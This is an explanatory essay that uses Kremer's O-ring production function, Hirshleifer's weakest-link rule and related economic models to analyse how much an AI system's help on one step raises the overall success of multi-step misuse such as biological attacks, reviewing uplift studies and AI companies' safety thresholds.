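# Kremer's O-ring model and multi-step misuse of AI: how much help on one step adds to the whole

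## The argument that help on one step changes little

In the study of AI risk, misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm. The cases that most concern governments and AI developers, such as biological attacks and intrusions into computer networks, are long projects with many steps, and someone who fails at one step usually gains nothing from completing the rest. An AI system may help a great deal with one step, such as finding and explaining published research, and hardly at all with another, such as careful laboratory work.

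Some researchers infer that help with only one step adds little danger. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring production function, in which output is the product of the quality of every task, is a natural way to express this inference mathematically, although writers on misuse more often speak of chains, bottlenecks or weak links. The inference matters in practice because AI companies test their models on single dangerous tasks before release and have to decide what a high score requires them to do.

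### Terms

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe misuse risks as those in which an AI system assists a human actor in causing harm. A pupil who has a translation app write the French homework misuses the app in a small way. The app works as its makers intended, but the pupil's purpose is wrong. The *actor* is the person or group with that purpose, in this case the pupil. A beginner and a nearly fluent speaker get quite different help from the same app. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, make the same point about biology. A lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and turn information into working capacity.

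*Uplift* is how much better a person can do with an AI system than the same person can do without it. The *baseline* is performance without the AI system, usually with ordinary internet access. If a home baker can make a passable sponge cake with cookbooks and a search engine, that cake is the baseline, and any improvement from using an AI assistant is uplift. An assistant that recites a recipe the baker would have found in two minutes provides no uplift.

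Researchers compare people who have AI help with people who don't, because the same person can't attempt a task for the first time under both conditions. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and randomly split each set in half. One half could use the internet and what they already knew, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also describes uplift studies as comparisons of this kind.

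Definitions of uplift vary. Chan and colleagues define capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, but their definition doesn't include a baseline. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, which Anterola and colleagues quote, sets the baseline for biological threats as the tools available in 2021. Two evaluators can therefore report different uplift for the same model even if they agree on what the model did.

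A *step-level test* evaluates one task from the chain. For the baker, it might be a quiz on why sponges sink. An *end-to-end test* requires the person to complete all the steps, or harmless stand-ins for them, in sequence. The baker would have to get the cake on the table by four o'clock on Saturday, and many people who would pass the quiz would fail this test by burning the cake.

A test can cover every stage and still test each step only separately. OpenAI's experiment had five tasks, one for each of five stages, but the designers based each task on a different process so that participants would not end up with a complete, usable one. Participants gave only written answers and never had to use the result of one stage in the next. The practice computer network that Anterola and colleagues use as evidence is closer to an end-to-end test, since an AI agent must work through a 32-step attack.

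### The argument in five premises

*Step quality*, q, is the probability that a step succeeds. If a step can go partly wrong, q can instead be the share of the final value that remains after the step's errors. The argument runs as follows.

1. Every step is necessary. If one fails, the project fails.
2. The chance of overall success is the product of the step qualities: P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.
3. An AI system raises the quality of only some steps.
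4. The other steps stay low.
5. So the chance of overall success rises little.

Suppose the baker now attempts a tiered wedding cake. The chance of finding a sound recipe is 0.5, of buying everything needed 0.9, of baking layers that rise 0.2, and of stacking and icing them without a collapse 0.2. Multiplied together, these give a 1.8 percent chance of success. An AI assistant that makes the recipe step certain raises this to 3.6 percent. Help with the recipe alone cannot raise it further, because a step's quality cannot exceed 1, and this limit is central to the argument. The chance of success has still doubled, however, so a reader of premise 5 needs to know whether "little" describes the absolute or the relative increase.

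Anterola and colleagues give the clearest formal version of the argument. They call the structure an AND-gate, after the logic circuit that switches on only when all its inputs are on, and they define each q as the chance of passing a step *given that the actor has passed all the earlier ones*. Under that definition, premise 2 is the chain rule of probability and holds for any project that fits premise 1. The argument then depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, which are factual claims about what AI systems help with and whether the remaining steps stay as they were.

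For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues divide the steps into those where the main barrier is information and those where it is physical or a matter of *tacit knowledge* (know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words). They write that, because of the AND-gate structure, "even very large uplift at informational stages" may not raise overall success substantially while the odds of completing the physical steps remain very low. They later call this the "weakest-link reassurance". The phrase is a little loose, because only the weakest link determines a chain's strength, while every step affects a product. The *limiting step*, which many sources call the bottleneck, is the step with the lowest quality for a given actor.

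### Who has argued this way

The best-known argument for considering more than a single step is in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The paper, by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and research institutes, reviews the public evidence on two ways AI might add to biological risk. Language models might give people information and help them plan, and specialised biological tools, which are models trained on biological data, might help people design something harmful.

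On the first, they observe that getting information is typically an early stage, and that no harm can follow until somebody makes and releases something dangerous. Those later stages require specialist training, equipment and materials, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Even if language models make information easier to get, they write, "the likelihood of a bio-attack may remain low due to these dependencies". On the second, they argue that the tools take expertise and resources to use, which confines the risk mainly to states and sophisticated users.

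The substance of premises 1, 3 and 4 is in the paper, but premise 5 is not quite there. Peppin and colleagues put no probabilities on the steps, and they call it an open question how easier access to information would change the overall likelihood of an attack. "May remain low" also doesn't describe how much the likelihood rises, which is the subject of premise 5, since a likelihood can go from one in a million to ten in a million and still be low. Their first recommendation is "whole-chain risk analysis", which would examine how AI systems affect every stage, including access to materials, skills and facilities, in place of assessments that look only at a model's knowledge of biology. They add that it would be "irresponsible" to read their findings as a dismissal of the risk.

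Their evidence has two weak points. They knew of no empirical study that connected information from language models to success at later stages, so their case for premise 4 rests on how hard those stages are for people in general. Nobody had measured whether the stages stay as hard for someone with an AI system. The review is also old by the standards of the field. It first appeared as a preprint in December 2024, and the four studies of information access in its table tested models no newer than Claude 3, which Anthropic released in early 2024.

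OpenAI made the central point before them, cautioning that "information access alone is insufficient to create a biological threat" and that its experiment did not test physical construction. Its graders applied premise 1 even within a single task. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps in the same category, on the grounds that the failure would have stopped everything after it.

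More recent reviews make the same argument more cautiously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites "some experts" who think novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and controlled materials and to carry out complicated procedures. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but "primarily affects digital rather than physical tasks", which nearly restates premise 3. They also warn that a high benchmark score does not show that anyone can complete an experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) makes the same distinction, reserving the term "real uplift risk" for gains in what an unskilled person can do in an actual laboratory, as opposed to gains in knowledge.

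In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that attempted computer attacks are numerous enough to study. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen attempted biological attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is "the actual barrier". The same article points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. That suggests the limiting step may often be the wish to do harm, which comes first in the chain that Peppin and colleagues describe. But without knowing which step holds people back, no one can be confident that AI has no effect on it.

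The most direct reply to Peppin and colleagues disputes how many steps AI affects. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared the abilities of ESM3, a protein-design model, with a chain of seven steps and concluded that it could make four of them easier. Drawing on a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, they argue that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain. They also ascribe to Peppin and colleagues the view that a tool matters only if it affects the chain single-handedly, which is a stronger claim than the one in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They acknowledge that the count of four is their subjective judgement of what is plausible, and they ran no experiment. Still, their reply shows that premise 3 is vague, because "only some steps" could mean one in seven or six in seven. The conclusion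 is much better supported in the first case.

Even some of those who state the argument most carefully doubt premise 4. Anterola and colleagues expect design tools and laboratory automation to turn some physical barriers into informational ones, and they call the reassurance a "monitored, time-limited assumption". The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also notes that skills that have served as barriers may become more widespread as laboratories automate.

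### What a high score should trigger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a set of measures against theft of the model and its use for weapons development. Testing had not shown that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, and the company called the step "precautionary and provisional". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards to new models as a precaution that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ho and Berg (2025) responded to Anthropic's decision with *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. In February 2026 Anthropic still wrote of a later model that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift" (quoted in Transformer).

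A company that accepts all five premises can treat a high score on one dangerous task as weak grounds for new safeguards, particularly since restrictions can also hamper legitimate research. A company that rejects premise 4 has reason to act on the score alone, because studies of whole projects are rare and expensive, and a model may be in public use before anyone finishes one. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends a middle course in which evaluators convert capability scores into estimates of risk, so that decision-makers can weigh the benefits of further safeguards against their drawbacks. The five premises are one way to make that conversion, and an error in any of them would affect the decision.

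How far the argument can excuse a company also depends on what the company has promised. Anterola and colleagues compare thresholds for computer attacks. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, applies when a model gives enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale", so the company could defend itself directly by showing that overall success rises little. OpenAI's "High" threshold, from April 2025, depends on what the model can do, and the same model could meet it without meeting Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's wording refers to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to carrying out computer attacks at scale, so an evaluator has to check premise 4.

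The opposing worry is that AI may improve the step that held people back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If such people lacked only expertise and could already do the other steps, help on that one step could change a great deal.

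## Kremer's O-ring production function

The effect that help on one step can have on the whole depends on how the steps combine. Under the *product rule*, premise 2 of the argument above, overall success is the product of the step qualities. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1993) uses this rule to model firms, wages and poor countries. The article is not about misuse, so some of its assumptions suit a firm better than they suit a person with a harmful project.

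Kremer named his model after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart soon after its launch in January 1986. The seal, in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket, was one of the shuttle's thousands of components. The air at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape, so the seal probably failed to close the gap as the joint flexed, and hot gas leaked through. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that no other part of the shuttle contributed. Kremer also notes that clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and that bad marketing can ruin a company whose design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

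### The function, symbol by symbol

Kremer's equation for a firm's expected output is

E(y) = kᵃ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) nB

- E(y) is expected output, meaning the average over many runs of the process.
- k is capital, such as ovens or machines, and a determines how strongly extra capital raises output. If a is 0.5, four times the capital doubles output.
- Each q is a worker's quality at one task, from 0 to 1.
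- n is the number of tasks. Kremer gives each task one worker, so n is also the number of workers.
- B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose a bakery has four tasks, one unit of capital and a B of 10 cakes a day. A perfect staff would produce 40 cakes a day. If every worker has a quality of 0.9, the product of the four qualities is about 0.66, so the bakery can expect about 26 cakes. For a single project, such as the wedding cake in the previous section, only the part in brackets matters. The other terms set the project's full value, and the part in brackets gives the share of that value the baker can expect.

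Kremer defines q as the expected share of the product's full value that remains after a worker has done the task. He gives three ways a worker could have a q of 0.95. The worker could do the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruin the product the other 5 percent, always do it slightly badly so that the product keeps 95 percent of its value, or do it perfectly half the time and otherwise make a mistake that cuts the value to 90 percent.

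All three give the same average but describe different outcomes. Ten tasks at 0.95 multiply to about 0.60. If any mistake ruins the product, about six products in ten come out perfect and the other four are worthless. If every worker always loses 5 percent of the value, every product comes out at about 60 percent of its full value. Kremer's firms care only about the average, so they have no reason to prefer one pattern to the other, but the difference matters to someone who attempts a project only once. Misuse is usually closer to the all-or-nothing case.

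Economists still build on the function. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb multiply task qualities in the same way. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) start from a similar idea to study runs of consecutive steps that firms hand to AI systems.

### What the equation assumes

Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent. If the chef burns the sauce, the waiter is no more likely to drop the plate. Without independence, multiplying the average qualities would not generally give the average output. The assumption is easier to accept for a firm with a different worker at each task than for one person who does everything, since someone who is careless at one step may well be careless at another. Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem by using conditional q's, but an evaluator can't get these by testing each step separately.

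Kremer also assumes that the technology fixes the number of tasks, at least initially, and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs, copywriters or quarterbacks cannot do the work of one good one. A firm can run the whole process as many times as it likes, but putting a second mediocre chef in a second kitchen does not improve the dinners from the first. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, accepts this for some jobs and adds a "Foolproof" sector in which two mediocre workers supply as much effective labour as one excellent one. For a misuse project, Kremer's assumption about quantity also rules out retrying a failed step, which a patient actor may well be able to do.

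### Why skill at one task depends on the others

The property that drives most of Kremer's results is that skill at one task is worth more when the other tasks are done well. To see it in the equation, raise one worker's quality, qᵢ, slightly and leave everyone else's alone. Output rises at the rate

∂y/∂qᵢ = kᵃ nB × (the product of all the other q's)

This rate is larger when the other workers are better. Its derivative with respect to the product of the other q's is kᵃ nB, which is greater than zero. Economists call this a positive *cross derivative*.

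The wedding cake example shows the size of the effect. The baker began with a 1.8 percent chance of success, with baking and icing both at 0.2. Raising baking to 0.3 adds 0.9 percentage points. If icing had been at 0.8, the same improvement would have added 3.6 points. The chance of success rises by half in both cases, and the next section discusses this difference between absolute and proportional gains. So the cross derivative supports the argument that help on one step adds little, provided that the person is bad at the other steps. It also implies that the help adds most for someone who is already good at them.

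In a labour market, the positive cross derivative leads firms to put workers of similar skill together. A restaurant with an excellent kitchen loses more from a clumsy waiter than a poor restaurant does, so it will outbid the poor restaurant for a good waiter. Kremer and Maskin (1996), in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, give the arithmetic for two-person firms. If two workers have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5, pairing workers of equal quality yields 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs yield 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. When output is simply the product of the two qualities, pairing equals produces more whenever the qualities differ, because q² + q′² then exceeds 2qq′. Kremer's examples are that McDonald's does not hire famous chefs and that Charlie Parker played with Dizzy Gillespie.

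The result needs employers who can see how skilled people are and compete for them. An organised group might manage some of that, but a lone actor has only one person's mix of skills. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) reviews estimates of the correlations between skills across whole populations. Those between cognitive and manual skills range from about −0.4 to 0.1, so someone with strong cognitive skills is not, on average, noticeably better at manual work. These are very broad categories, though, and a trained laboratory scientist has practised both.

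### Wages and development

Kremer wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. If workers of equal skill work together, every q in a firm is the same and the product becomes qⁿ, which magnifies small differences in skill. Skilled workers also get more capital, because they waste less of it. Together, these effects make wages rise with q to the power n/(1 − a). With ten tasks and an a of one third, the exponent is 15, so workers with a q of 0.99 earn about 1.9 times as much as workers with a q of 0.95. Kremer offers this as part of the explanation for why American income per head is twenty times that of Bangladesh, even after adjusting for prices, but he grants that each of the facts he cites may have several causes. Later evidence on matching is at least compatible with the model. Freund (2025), in *Superstar Teams*, finds patterns in German data consistent with workers'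 talents being complementary, and attributes a significant share of the growth in inequality between firms to stronger sorting of workers since the mid-1980s.

### Two weak tasks

Kremer uses the function to show how much a bottleneck can reduce output. Suppose that making a good takes n tasks and that the quality of every worker in the economy halves in two of them, say machine maintenance and accounting. The ranking of workers stays the same, so nobody changes firm. Because the function multiplies the task qualities together, each firm's output falls to ½ × ½ = ¼ of its previous level, a drop of 75 percent.

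Output falls by 75 percent whether the two weak tasks are among five or among fifty, because the model multiplies the tasks' quality levels together. If output were instead the average of ten equally good tasks, halving the quality of two of them would reduce it by only 10 percent.

The harm also spreads to tasks whose quality has not changed. Because the cross derivative is positive, the return to skill in the other n − 2 tasks falls by 75 percent too, so workers there have less reason to train. As they train less, output falls further. Similarly, a would-be attacker has little reason to practise a difficult step while another step is hopeless. Help that fixes the hopeless step could therefore increase the effort put into the others, an indirect effect that multiplying fixed q's leaves out.

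### Tasks in sequence

In the basic model, all the tasks happen at once. Kremer also analyzes a version with stages, in which workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. His example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the figure was acceptable. In the staged version, a worker either succeeds, with probability q, or ruins the item completely, so only the all-or-nothing reading of q applies.

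Let pᵢ be the price of the half-finished good after stage i. A firm at that stage buys its input for pᵢ₋₁ and expects to sell qᵢpᵢ worth of output. Competition drives profit to zero, which leaves the worker a wage of

w(qᵢ) = qᵢpᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

An extra 0.1 of quality is therefore worth 0.1 × pᵢ, which increases with each stage because the price does. If a better worker were at an earlier stage than a worse one, the two could swap places and raise their total income. In equilibrium the most skilled people work at the end, where a mistake destroys the most valuable material. Kremer uses this to help explain why poor countries concentrate on farming and other early stages of production. El Salvador had a twelfth of Canada's arable land per head, but agriculture made up 19 percent of its economy, compared with 3 percent of Canada's.

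The order of the steps does not change the chance of finishing, but it does change how much work is wasted on failures. Suppose a baker starts 100 cakes, with a quality of 0.5 at baking and 0.9 at icing. Fifty cakes reach the icing stage and 45 survive it. If the two qualities are swapped, 90 cakes reach the icing stage and 45 still survive, so the baker ices 40 more cakes without finishing any more. Peppin and colleagues place the steps that need specialist training and equipment late in a biological project. An actor who is weak at those steps therefore does all the earlier work before failing. Failing early saves work only if the actor can tell that the step has failed, and a novice may not notice.

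### How many tasks to attempt

Kremer next lets firms choose n. A manufacturer can make a simple $150 video player or an $800 machine with a timer and remote control, and a farmer can scatter seed or build terraces and dig irrigation ditches. Each extra task adds value if everything goes well, though by less and less, and it also adds one more chance to spoil the whole. Writing B(n) for the value per task when nobody makes a mistake, and B′(n) for its rate of increase, Kremer finds that the best n satisfies

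−log(q) = B′(n)/B(n)

The left side is roughly the share of output that one more task puts at risk, and the right side is the proportional gain in value from adding it. Better workers risk less with each added task, so they take on more tasks. If B(n) grew with the square root of n, for instance, workers with a skill of 0.95 would do best with about 10 tasks and workers with a skill of 0.99 with about 50. Both groups would have almost the same chance of a perfect product, about 60 percent, because the better workers would have used their advantage to attempt a more ambitious product. A person who gains skill from an AI system might also attempt a more ambitious project, and a study that holds the project fixed would not measure that change.

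In the model, n has to count real opportunities for error. Kremer excludes mere division of labour, since a car is no more likely to fall apart because one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut. But he concedes that it is hard to say how many tasks a job contains. In his example, waiting tables can be treated as one task at 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, bringing the food and settling the bill) at about 0.99 each. Both descriptions are correct, because 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.97.

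The number of steps in a project is thus partly a convention and does not by itself measure how hard the project is. An analyst who splits the waiter's job into three parts but leaves each at 0.97 lowers the waiter's calculated quality to 0.91 without any change in the work. The fraction of steps that an AI system makes easier also depends on how the project is divided. Qureshi and colleagues counted four out of seven for the protein-design model ESM3, but merging those four into a single design step would make it one out of four. The combined quality of the affected steps, before and after the help, does not depend on how the analyst divides them.

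### Where Kremer limits the model

Much of Kremer's analysis still holds if the product of the q's is replaced by another symmetric function with a positive cross derivative. He gives a version with decreasing returns, in which output is the product of the qualities raised to a power smaller than 1/n. Firms still group workers of similar skill, but differences in skill now produce proportionally smaller differences in output. With ten tasks and a power of 1/20, halving the quality of two tasks reduces output by about 7 percent, compared with 75 percent under the original function. Kremer writes that the right assumption is an empirical question and presumably differs between industries. When each q is the chance of passing a necessary step, there is less freedom to choose the function because the chance of passing every step is the product itself, so decreasing returns are plausible only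 where a failed step still leaves something of value.

Tasks may also differ in weight, as an orchestra's sound may depend more on the violinist than on the cellist. Kremer and Maskin study a firm whose output is the assistant's quality times the *square* of the manager's, and find that mixed pairs can be best. With two workers at 0.9 and two at 0.6, mixed pairs managed by the better worker yield 0.97 in total, against 0.95 for pairs of equals. Once the better worker is more than about 1.6 times as good as the other, pairing equals yields more. Squaring a quality has the same effect as counting the task twice, so a disagreement about weights can be another form of the waiter problem.

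The sharpest departure is the backup pilot. If two people can each fly the plane, the flight fails only when both do, and the quality of the task becomes

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) = q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂

The cross derivative is now −1, so a better pilot makes the backup less valuable, and the best arrangement pairs the strongest with the weakest. If two pilots each succeed with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.5, pairing like with like gives one flight a 0.99 chance of success and the other 0.75, while mixed crews give both flights 0.95. A misuse project has the same structure wherever an actor has a second route past a step or can retry it, which a later section examines.

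The formula for a backup still assumes that failures are independent, but those of Challenger's O-rings were not. Each booster joint had a second O-ring behind the first. If each ring had held nine times in ten, independently of the other, at least one would have held 99 times in 100. But the same flexing opened the gap at both rings. For this reason, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center stopped classifying the joint as redundant in December 1982. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA and at the manufacturer, Thiokol, continued to treat the second ring as a working backup.

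## Improving one step under the product rule and the weakest-link rule

Suppose a project has no backups, the actor gets one attempt, and help with one step doesn't change the quality of the others. A few lines of algebra then show how much the help adds. Later sections relax each condition.

### The gain from one step

Pick one step, with quality q, and write R for the product of all the other qualities. Under the product rule, the chance of overall success is

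P = q × R

If help raises the step's quality to q′, the chance becomes q′ × R. Dividing the new chance by the old one gives the *proportional gain*, the factor by which the chance of success rises:

q′R ÷ qR = q′/q

R cancels out. Raising a step from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the chance of success, whether the rest of the project is nearly certain to work or nearly certain to fail. Subtracting the old chance from the new one gives the *absolute gain*, which is the rise in percentage points:

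q′R − qR = (q′ − q) × R

Under the product rule, the percentage-point gain from improving one step depends on how likely the other steps are to succeed. If the other steps together succeed 90 percent of the time, raising one step's chance of success from 20 to 40 percent adds 18 percentage points to the chance that the whole task succeeds. If they succeed 1 percent of the time, the same improvement adds 0.2 points.

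Help with a step of quality q can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/q, because quality cannot exceed 1. The limit is about 1.11 for a step the actor already passes nine times in ten, and 100 for a step the actor passes one time in a hundred.

The proportional gain is much easier to estimate than the absolute gain. If the AI system's help on one step does not affect the others, an evaluator can calculate the proportional gain by measuring that step with and without the system. To calculate the absolute gain, the evaluator also needs R, and therefore an estimate of every other step.

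### A chain of five steps

An abstract chain has five steps with qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0324, so the actor succeeds 3.24 percent of the time. The fifth step is the limiting step. The table shows the effect of making one step perfect while the others stay the same.

| Step made perfect | Original quality | Overall success | Proportional gain (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
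| First | 0.9 | 3.6% | 1.11 |
| Second | 0.9 | 3.6% | 1.11 |
| Third | 0.8 | 4.05% | 1.25 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 6.48% | 2 |
| Fifth | 0.1 | 32.4% | 10 |

Perfect help with the first step adds about a third of a percentage point to overall success. But raising the quality of the fifth step to only 0.5, so that the actor still fails there half the time, increases overall success to 16.2 percent, five times the original figure.

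Making the first four steps perfect and leaving the fifth at 0.1 gives the actor a 10 percent chance of success. Raising only the fifth step, from 0.1 to about 0.31, would give the same chance. The number of steps an AI system makes easier is therefore a poor guide to how much it raises the overall chance of success.

A small improvement in every step also helps. If the quality of each of the five steps rises by a tenth of its value, so that 0.9 becomes 0.99 and 0.1 becomes 0.11, the chance of overall success is multiplied by 1.1 to the fifth power, or about 1.61, and rises to 5.2 percent.

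The same rise in a test score can affect overall success quite differently at different steps. A rise of ten percentage points at the first step, from 0.9 to 1, multiplies overall success by 1.11, while the same rise at the fifth step, from 0.1 to 0.2, doubles it.

When AI helps with two steps, the proportional gains multiply, but the percentage points each improvement appears to add depend on which came first. Suppose one AI system makes the fourth step perfect and a later system raises the fifth to 0.5. The chance of overall success rises from 3.24 to 6.48 and then to 32.4 percent, so the earlier system appears to add only 3 points and the later one 26. If the fifth step had improved first, it would have added 13 points and the fourth step 16. Help with the fourth step doubles the chance of success in either order, and help with the fifth multiplies it by five. A company that looks only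 at percentage points could dismiss the first system as harmless, although it doubles the number of points that any later help with the fifth step adds.

Which actor benefits more can also depend on the measure used. Compare the actor above with a more experienced one, whose qualities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and who succeeds 39 percent of the time. An AI system that brings anyone up to 0.9 on the fourth step multiplies the first actor's chance of success by 1.8 and the experienced actor's by only 1.125. But the experienced actor gains more in percentage points, 4.9 compared with 2.6.

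### The weakest-link rule

Under the weakest-link rule, overall success equals the lowest step quality:

P = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Under the weakest-link rule, the five-step chain succeeds 10 percent of the time. Making the first step perfect, or even all of the first four, changes nothing. Raising the fifth step's success rate to 50 percent raises the chain's to 50 percent. The fourth and fifth steps are then equally weak, so further help with the fifth adds nothing unless the fourth improves too.

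The weakest-link rule is exact if anyone who passes the hardest step will certainly pass all the others. A high jumper who can clear two metres today can also clear every lower bar, so the chance of clearing a whole set of bars is the chance of clearing the highest. If steps fail independently, the product rule applies and success is less likely, because the actor can also fail at the easier steps. Under both rules, the chance of completing the whole chain can't exceed the chance of completing its hardest step.

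Economists know the weakest-link rule mainly from Jack Hirshleifer's work on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group regardless of who provides them. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast, and the sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dyke. If three neighbours build dykes of one, two and three metres, everyone has one metre of protection.

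In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), Hirshleifer writes the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is what the whole community gets. Under the *summation rule*, X is the total of the contributions, and under the *best-shot rule*, it is the largest single contribution. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders (summation) or, if the wall is uneven, on its lowest point (weakest link). If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter (best shot). Varian adds that many real systems mix the three.

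The next table applies these rules to the five-step chain. It uses the average instead of the sum so the result stays between 0 and 100 percent.

| Change to the chain | Product | Weakest link | Average | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24% | 10% | 64% | 90% |
| First step to 1 | 3.6% | 10% | 66% | 100% |
| Fifth step to 0.5 | 16.2% | 50% | 72% | 90% |
| First four steps to 1 | 10% | 10% | 82% | 100% |
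| Every step up by a tenth | 5.2% | 11% | 70% | 99% |

Reporting a model's average score on separate tasks applies the summation rule, even if the tasks come from a chain in which every step is necessary. In the table, perfecting the first four steps raises the average by 18 points, while improving the fifth to 0.5 raises it by 8. The product and weakest-link rules both rank improving the fifth step higher.

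The best-shot rule applies instead when an actor has several routes to the same end and needs only one to succeed. Help with the worst route then adds nothing unless it makes that route better than the best one.

Hirshleifer also describes rules between summation and the weakest link. Each is a weighted sum in which a contribution's weight depends on its rank from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary sum, and if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, it is the minimum. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the three dykes provide two metres of protection, and raising the middle one helps half as much as raising the lowest.

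Which rule applies affects where people put their effort. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule nobody has a reason to do more than the person who does least, because extra effort is wasted. An actor under this rule also gains nothing from practising any step but the weakest. Under the product rule, practice at any imperfect step helps at least a little, as long as no other step is impossible.

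Brooks objects that the island does not fit the weakest-link rule very well. An inhabitant who wants more protection than the neighbours provide can build a dyke all the way around their own land and stay dry when the rest of the island floods. So a weak link limits the whole only if nobody can bypass it. Anyone who calls a step of a misuse project the bottleneck is assuming that nobody can bypass that step.

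### Between the product and the minimum

In *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007), the economist Charles I. Jones (not the Jones of the Foolproof sector) uses a single function that includes the weakest-link rule and a close relative of the product rule. He introduces the problem with a sock factory, where instructions are of little use if the firm can't import knitting machines or buy thread, its property isn't secure, and it doesn't know where to sell the socks. This is much like the argument that information alone does little for a would-be attacker. But Jones adds that fixing the *last* bottleneck can have large effects, which may help to explain why some poor countries suddenly grow very fast.

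For n activities with performance levels z₁ to zₙ, the function is

Y = [(z₁ʳ + z₂ʳ + … + zₙʳ) ÷ n]^(1/r)

Statisticians call this a power mean. Economists call it a *constant-elasticity function* because its elasticity of substitution is always 1/(1 − r). This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. The lower r is, the harder it is for strength in one activity to make up for weakness in another.

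Jones (2010) explains in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* that particular values of r give familiar averages. The table applies four of them to the five-step chain.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Type of average | Value for the chain | Factor if the first step rises to 1 | Factor if the fifth step rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Arithmetic mean | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
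| Approaching 0 | 1 | Geometric mean | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.38 |
| −1 | 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 0.32 | 1.01 | 2.07 |
| Approaching −∞ | 0 | Minimum | 0.10 | 1 | 5 |

As r falls, help with the first step matters less and help with the fifth matters more. As r grows without limit, the function approaches the maximum, which is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, use a function of the same family to study "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, their names for the cases between Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules.

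The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product. The five qualities have a product of 0.0324 and a geometric mean of 0.50. Raising the fifth step from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the product by five but the geometric mean by only 1.38, the fifth root of five.

Jones prefers the version with the root. If workers in rich countries do five tasks perfectly and workers in poor countries succeed at each task half the time, rich countries produce 2⁵ = 32 times as much in Kremer's model but only twice as much with the root. Both versions give zero output if any task fails completely, so both fit the O-ring story, and Jones calls the steeper version arbitrary.

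That objection is reasonable for a model of national income but much weaker for a misuse project. Someone with a 50% chance of completing each of five independent steps has a 1 in 32 chance of completing all five, and there is no reason to take a root of that number. The constant-elasticity function is more useful when steps can partly succeed and the final result is a matter of degree.

Economists sometimes confuse the product rule with the weakest-link rule. Jones describes Kremer's model as one in which inputs combine "in a Leontief fashion", the economist's term for the weakest-link rule. That is true of the *number* of workers, because Kremer requires one for each task and a spare worker at one task cannot fill a gap at another. But Kremer multiplies the workers' *quality*. Anyone who takes "O-ring" to mean "weakest link" will conclude that help away from the limiting step is worthless,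 which Kremer's equation does not imply.

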